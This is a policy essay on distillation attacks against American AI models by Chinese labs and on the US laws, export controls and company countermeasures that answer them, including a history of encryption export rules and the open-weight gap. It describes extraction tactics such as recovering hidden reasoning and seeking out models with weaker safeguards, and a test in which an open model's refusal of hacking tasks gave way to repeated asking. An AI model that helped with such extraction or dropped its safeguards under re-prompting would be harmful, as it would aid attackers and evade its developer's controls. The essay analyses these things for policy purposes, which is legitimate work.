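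Officials have since said more than they have done. In July a senior White House official accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build its Kimi K3 model (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency issued a joint warning (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). But Uren recounts a Reuters report that the administration had prepared to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on the Entity List and then held back to avoid a dispute with Beijing.

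The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would turn some of the memorandum into law. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to assess which foreign groups had carried out "model extraction attacks" or sold access to the attackers, and the government would publish a list of attackers. A committee of officials would vote on adding them to the Entity List, and the president could freeze their assets. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 on 22 April, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

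The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), as Huizenga introduced it, defines its targets more broadly than the speeches about China suggest. Unauthorised extraction can count as an attack merely because it breaks a provider's rule against using its answers to train another model. Any foreign person who does this counts as an "entity of concern". Read literally, the bill could put a French start-up on the list for training a small model on Claude's answers, even if the start-up used its own name and credit card. Congress could avoid this by defining an attack as extraction that involves fraud or the evasion of a ban.

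None of these measures directly requires a provider to find out who its customers are.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Duty to verify customers? | Penalties for offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House memorandum | Issued in April | No | A promise to consider them |
| Model Theft Act | Approved by a House committee | No | Public listing, export restrictions, possible sanctions |
| Information-sharing bill | Introduced | No | None for distillation |
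| Bill for federal guidance | Introduced | No | None apparent |
| Anthropic's repeated identity checks | In use | By company policy, for suspicious accounts | Loss of the account |

Sanctions could indirectly require American companies to screen their customers, because the companies could not serve DeepSeek if the president froze its assets. Adding a laboratory to the Entity List is less certain to have that effect. CNAS wrote on 2 June that BIS did not treat use of a model through an API as an item under its rules, so listing a laboratory might not stop an American provider from answering its requests. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic took the opposite position ten days later.

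### Anthropic's countermeasures in October

While Congress considered penalties, Anthropic tried to make its models' answers less useful to copy. Distillers most value the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. Anthropic already encrypted this reasoning and showed customers only a summary, but laboratories had found ways to recover the full version.

One new measure, which Anthropic calls "preserved thinking", checks that nobody has altered the part of a conversation that comes before a piece of encrypted reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that on several models the check applies only to API accounts created since 31 August 2026, where the company saw the most abuse. On the newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to every API account. The check also covers customers on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. This avoids part of the visibility problem,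 because the protection works even where Anthropic cannot see who the customer is.

Anthropic has also improved the classifiers that block attempts to extract reasoning, and it tightens the limits on accounts that keep trying. Since 24 September it has charged for requests blocked by sufficiently accurate safeguards, according to 许 in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report on the measures. The extraction classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 1 in 1,000 legitimate requests, but a business sending a million typical requests a month could still have several hundred blocked and would have to pay for them.

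Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the new methods cut the data that distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. Ten times as much data gets through with a 90 percent cut as with a 99 percent cut. If Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day fell by 90 percent, Alibaba would still collect about twice as many each day as DeepSeek did in the whole campaign disclosed in February.

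The figure also covers only Claude. Anthropic saw researchers at Z.ai give up on extracting Fable's hacking skills and turn to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Anthropic says it has turned away meaningful revenue, covering trillions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process). A provider that does less can keep that revenue, at least until its customers start competing with it, so voluntary action may leave much of the traffic with the provider that does the least.

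### How much do copied answers teach?

Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher, estimated in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the exchanges disclosed in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS compared this with the roughly 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples used to refine DeepSeek's R1 model, and concluded that the total was orders of magnitude larger even when divided among three companies. An equal split would give each company 8 to 21 times as many tokens as the R1 examples, but the actual split was far from equal. If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were of average length, they contained only about 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, fewer than the R1 examples.

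Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, similarly argued that DeepSeek had taken far less than the other two and yet was among China's strongest developers. That was a good argument in July, but in September Anthropic attributed 12.1 million exchanges over 14 days to DeepSeek, about 80 times the earlier total. DeepSeek is therefore no longer a convincing example of a company that barely distils.

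An experiment by Anthropic comes closer than volume does to measuring the benefit of distillation. A model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8 percent. This is strong evidence that hiding the reasoning makes distillation less effective. Measuring distillation's total benefit would also require the same model's score without training on any of Claude's answers.

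The direct test of how much copied data helps a leading Chinese model would be to train the model twice, with and without that data. CNAS says this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that outsiders do not have. It argues instead that well-funded companies would be unlikely to run such large campaigns if they gained nothing. That is a persuasive argument for some benefit, but resellers charge so little for the answers that a company might buy them for a modest improvement. Z.ai's next model was reportedly delayed, partly because American companies had become better at blocking such copying, which suggests that the improvement is sometimes larger.

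### Is it theft?

Sokhansanj argues that distillation itself is not theft under American law. Copyright generally does not protect text that an AI wrote without enough human authorship, and it is hard to call an answer a trade secret when any customer can get it. Breaking a website's terms is usually not a computer crime either, because the Supreme Court read the main hacking law narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Using false accounts to return after a ban is more likely to be illegal, and paying with stolen cards is clearly illegal.

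He acknowledged that the trade-secret argument would be different if distillers could obtain a model's full hidden reasoning, but wrote that there was no evidence of this. Two months later, Anthropic reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had obtained it. Anthropic had encrypted the reasoning to keep it secret, so it now has a much better trade-secret case, at least for that part of the data.

Treating all distillation as theft would affect people with no connection to China. IAPS wants Congress to link extraction attacks to trade-secret theft so that the government can use an existing sanctions law. Sokhansanj worries that the same idea would spread into private lawsuits and give AI companies control over what others learn from their models' answers. American companies also distil one another's models. Elon Musk testified in 2026 that his company xAI had done so to some extent with OpenAI's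 models.

Critics also see some hypocrisy in the complaint. Fortune (2026) discussed Anthropic's accusations alongside the company's own $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books. That history weakens Anthropic's moral case, but it has little bearing on whether providers should be able to exclude customers who use false names. A law against fraudulent access would cover nearly everything Anthropic described in February, without deciding who owns a model's answers.

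## Models and software that anyone can download

On 23 October 2026 Moonshot began selling access to a new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, through its own API. It promised to publish the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and did so. For twelve days Moonshot could have asked any customer for a passport, monitored their use and closed their account. Now anyone can download the weights and run the model privately, without an account that Moonshot could monitor or close.

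A website that hosts model weights can check who downloads them, but not who receives copies from those people. Meta tried selective access in February 2023, when it gave its first Llama model only to researchers who applied. Within about a week, someone had posted a link to the weights on a public forum. One wrongly approved download may therefore supply everybody, and the developer cannot undo it the way a bank can close an account it wrongly opened.

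The developer also loses its other safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that monitoring, filters and bans all depend on controlling access to the model. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests before they publish it, but users with the weights can often undo that training. AISI did not need to undo it when it tested leading open-weight models on hacking tasks in 2026. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a task, the testers asked again a few times and it complied.

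Hardware still limits anyone who downloads a model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Amazon Ergo as the best American open-weight model. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up 550 gigabytes at four bits each. One server with eight H200s has about 1,130 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the model, and its total processing performance is roughly 1 percent of the threshold in BIS's November rule on rented computing. The rule can therefore hinder a Chinese company that wants to serve such a model to millions of people, but not one that needs a single copy for its own engineers.

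### Published files and the export rules

The EAR do not apply to most published software and technology. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified material counts as published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and posting it on an open website is enough. An American developer that posts its model weights on such a site therefore needs no export licence, even though people in Beijing can download them, and these rules do not require it to find out who does.

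Many "open" models come with conditions. Meta's Llama licences, for example, have required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. It is unclear under the regulation whether such a condition counts as a restriction on further dissemination. The regulation also covers material submitted to co-authors, editors or researchers with the intention of publishing it, but it is unclear whether this protects a developer who shares weights with a university a month before release.

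The exclusion has two exceptions, one for some encryption software and one for files that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a gun or its frame. Those files stay under the EAR even when they are on the internet. BIS could try to add a third exception for the weights of dangerous models. The gun files are a useful precedent because BIS controls them for what they do in a machine, not for what a reader could learn from them. But an exception makes publication unlawful only for people whom American courts can reach, and it would not have stopped Moonshot.

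### The weights control that BIS never enforced

BIS came closest to licensing models in January 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule created a classification for model weights, 4E091, alongside its controls on chips. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) applied the classification to unpublished weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, including fine-tuning but not the collection of training data. BIS based the threshold on computation because it is a reasonable proxy for ability and developers plan it in advance. It did not control models below the threshold because their weights were already stored all over the world and foreign companies offered similar models.

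The table applies the rule to an American developer, assuming that no published model is yet as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ operations.

| What the developer does | Result under the 2025 rule |
|---|---|
| Publishes the weights of a model of any size | No licence |
| Sends a Brazilian company the weights of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations | No licence |
| Sends a Brazilian company the weights of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |
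| Sends the same weights to a Canadian company in Canada | Licence exception, if the recipient meets security conditions |
| Lets a Brazilian customer use the same model through an API | No new restriction |
| Lets an Indian employee in San Francisco work with the weights | No licence |

The last two rows are the opposite of Lutnick's June 2026 order to Anthropic, which covered both foreign users and foreign staff. In 2025 BIS wanted foreigners to benefit from advanced models through APIs while the model files stayed in secure locations. That approach fit the risk much better, because a provider can cut off a user but cannot recover a file.

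BIS gave two reasons for excluding published weights from the control. It knew of no open-weight model trained with as many as 10²⁶ operations, and it judged that the benefits of openness outweighed the risks "for now". The benefits included independent safety research and products from small companies, such as translation software. Within limits, users could also privately train a published model further without bringing it under the control.

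There was also a moving floor. A closed model escaped the control if its training took fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model. In effect:

threshold = the larger of 10²⁶ and C

where C is the computation needed to train a model as capable as the best published one. If C rose to 4 × 10²⁶, an American company could export the weights of any closed model trained with less than that. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a weaker model than the one they could download. The reasoning is sound, but it meant that a Chinese laboratory could loosen an American export control by publishing a better model.

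Companies were supposed to comply from 15 May 2025. Shortly before then, Kessler told BIS's enforcement officials not to enforce any of the rule, including 4E091, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS did not remove the classification from the regulations until 19 November 2026. BIS never enforced it, so there is no evidence of how well it would have worked or how many licences companies would have sought.

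### When download sites had to check addresses

The United States has tried to control downloads before. In the 1990s officials worried that strong encryption would protect foreign governments and criminals from American eavesdropping. They treated encryption software as a munition until December 1996, when President Clinton moved control of most of it to the Commerce Department. *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), the new rule from BIS's predecessor, the Bureau of Export Administration, required a licence for every destination except Canada, unless an exception applied, and withdrew the usual exclusion for published software.

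Under this rule, putting encryption software on a website that foreigners could reach counted as an export, unless the person responsible took adequate precautions. The site had to check the address of every computer requesting the file and verify that it was in the United States. It also had to warn users that they could not export the software without a licence, and each user had to acknowledge the warning. A site could use other precautions only if officials approved them in writing.

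The government controlled the same code differently depending on how people shared it. A printed book of encryption source code was exempt, but the same text on a disk was not. In 1997 supporters of the encryption program PGP used this exemption to print its source code in books, ship them to Europe and scan the pages, which no rule on download sites could have prevented.

Clinton had also declared that exports could do harm even if comparable products "are or appear to be available" abroad, and that courts could not review the question. Officials therefore did not have to show that the controls worked, but the declaration did not make foreign software any less available.

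### The encryption cases

Three Americans challenged the export controls on encryption in court. The engineer Phil Karn had permission to export a book on cryptography but not a disk containing the same code. A federal judge dismissed his case in 1996, and an appeals court sent it back to the lower court after the Commerce Department took over the controls.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued the US government for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled two to one that requiring him to get a licence before publishing source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint on speech. The court then withdrew that opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

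The law professor Peter Junger wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court did not decide whether the export controls on encryption were lawful, and sent the case back to the lower court to consider the new export rules.

These cases leave open whether the government can restrict the publication of code, though people sometimes cite them as proof that it cannot. The only appellate ruling against the licensing system was withdrawn, and even the Sixth Circuit accepted that national security could justify some limits.

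### What remains of the download checks

In January 2000 the US government let people post public encryption source code without prior review if they notified officials. In October it extended this to free programs compiled from such code, and the Federal Register (2000) confirmed that these programs no longer needed the access checks. BIS's *Revisions and Clarifications to Encryption Controls in the Export Administration Regulations* (2002) expanded the easier treatment of mass-market products.

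BIS's *§ 734.17 Export of encryption source code and object code software* still requires checks on downloads of some commercial encryption products, but for a narrower purpose than before.

| | 1996 rule | Current rule |
|---|---|---|
| Address check | The computer must be in the United States | A computer outside four English-speaking countries must not have a foreign government's address |
| Notice | Further export needs a licence | Further export needs a licence or other authorisation |
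| User's acknowledgement | The user understands the controls | The user also confirms that the software is not for a government |
| Public source code in electronic form | Controlled | Outside the EAR, if it meets BIS's conditions |

The current check looks for addresses such as ".gov" and ".mil". A foreign intelligence officer with a home internet connection would pass it, but would still have to lie in the acknowledgement. The check is cheap to run and does not inconvenience ordinary users, but it probably stops only people who are not trying to hide their government ties.

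### Why models differ from encryption software

A download site for weights could easily copy the 1996 checks, but they would fail for the same reasons. A foreign user can get an American IP address through a VPN, and an American who passes the checks honestly can post the file somewhere else. The file's size is little obstacle, since Ergo's 550 gigabytes take a little over an hour to download on a gigabit connection. Of the old workarounds, only printing it as a book is no longer practical, because the model would fill 220 million pages at 5,000 numbers to a page.

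Controlling model weights is more promising than controlling encryption in two ways. Any home computer could run PGP, while the largest models need scarce processors that governments already license. A competent programmer abroad could write an encryption program from a published description, but only a few companies can train a leading model. Withholding an American model could therefore deny foreigners something they could not easily replace, as long as nobody else publishes one as good.

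The constitutional objection also looks weaker for weights than for source code, because programmers read source code but nobody reads a trillion parameters to learn an idea. In 1996 the government argued that it controlled encryption software for what it did, not what it expressed, and that argument suits weights better. However, researchers do publish weights so that others can examine and test them, which BIS counted among the benefits of publication in 2025. No court appears to have decided whether publishing weights is protected speech.

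### How far behind open models are

Raschka measured the gap in days, using an index that combines many tests. For each open-weight model, he counted the days between its release and that of the first publicly available closed model with an equal or better score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored level with Claude Fable 5.1 and was 64 days behind when its weights came out. By 3 December, with no stronger open model available, the lag had grown to 93 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, compared with 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best public model. Most earlier open models had been further behind on release, including DeepSeek's R1 at 130 days and Kimi K3 at 95.

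Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI, a research group, found that open models lagged by an average of 4 months on its own index between January and May 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the usual gap at 6 to 18 months.

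The gap between open and closed models in hacking ability matters most for customer checks, because hacking is what providers now check people for. AISI's tests put GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months for the open models it tested through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of 6 to 7 months for the newer GLM-5.3 in October 2026. AISI's 7-month figure comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a Claude model released nearly seven months earlier, at about half the cost.

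All these figures compare open models with closed models that companies have released. A laboratory may have kept a better model private for months, so the gap between the best existing models and those anyone can download may be larger than the figures show.

### How much a check on hosted models protects

In June 2026 the Commerce Department cut every foreigner off from Claude Fable 5. By 4 November, less than five months later, Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 on Raschka's index. Amazon, whose report on Fable 5 had prompted the June order, published Ergo, which matched Fable 5 on the index on 1 December. The index measures general ability, while the government was concerned about hacking, but a ban on Fable 5 would now withhold much less than it did in June.

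The best argument for customer checks is that a few months can be enough to repair software. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare, because defenders can use the strongest closed models before attackers have something similar without safeguards. Those months matter more after a sudden advance. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that nobody could predict from past gaps how soon open models would catch up. Checks may also lengthen the lead by making distillation harder.

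But defenders have to use the time. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI points out in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, while a hospital needs longer. If hospitals are no better protected after six months, the check will only have postponed the harm.

Critics reply that checks mainly burden honest users, since a criminal can turn to an open model. Their case is strong for abilities that open models already have. OpenAI requires verification for code that demonstrates a published flaw, but Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dangerous biology tasks in its tests. A provider that requires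 verification for such work sends some attackers to open models, where nobody can monitor them.

Their case is much weaker for abilities that only the newest models have, because an attacker who is denied access to those models has no equal substitute. It also assumes that open-weight developers will keep publishing their strongest models.

A sensible rule would, like 4E091, set a threshold that rises as open models improve. Providers would have to check customers only for access to dangerous abilities that the best open model lacks, and could drop the check for each ability when an open model caught up. Officials would need to test new open models within weeks, since a six-month review could last longer than closed models' lead over open ones.

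### Stolen weights and private transfers

A licence is more useful while a file is still private, because officials can identify both the sender and the recipient. Suppose an American developer wants to store a model in São Paulo so that Brazilian customers get faster answers. Before approving the transfer, BIS could require guards, encryption and limits on which staff can access the weights. If the developer wants to give a copy to a Brazilian bank, BIS can investigate the bank's owners and forbid the bank to pass the copy on. The bank could still do so, but it would be the only suspect.

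Thieves do not apply for export licences, so export law helps against the theft of model weights mainly through the security conditions it can impose on lawful holders and the extra charge it gives prosecutors against an employee who sends weights abroad. An intelligence service that steals a model has good reason to keep it secret, so the number of users stays small and chip controls still limit how widely the service can run the model. If a thief posts the weights online, the result for everyone else is the same as if the developer had published them. The EAR's definition of "published" does not specify whether the owner must have agreed.

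BIS removed 4E091 and, as far as the published summaries of the November rule show, did not replace it with another classification for weights. Rules on weapons, military users and listed companies can still require a licence for unpublished weights, and BIS can send a developer a letter like the one Anthropic received. Otherwise, it appears that the developer can send the weights of its best model to the bank in São Paulo without a licence, even though it needs one to ship the bank a single H200.
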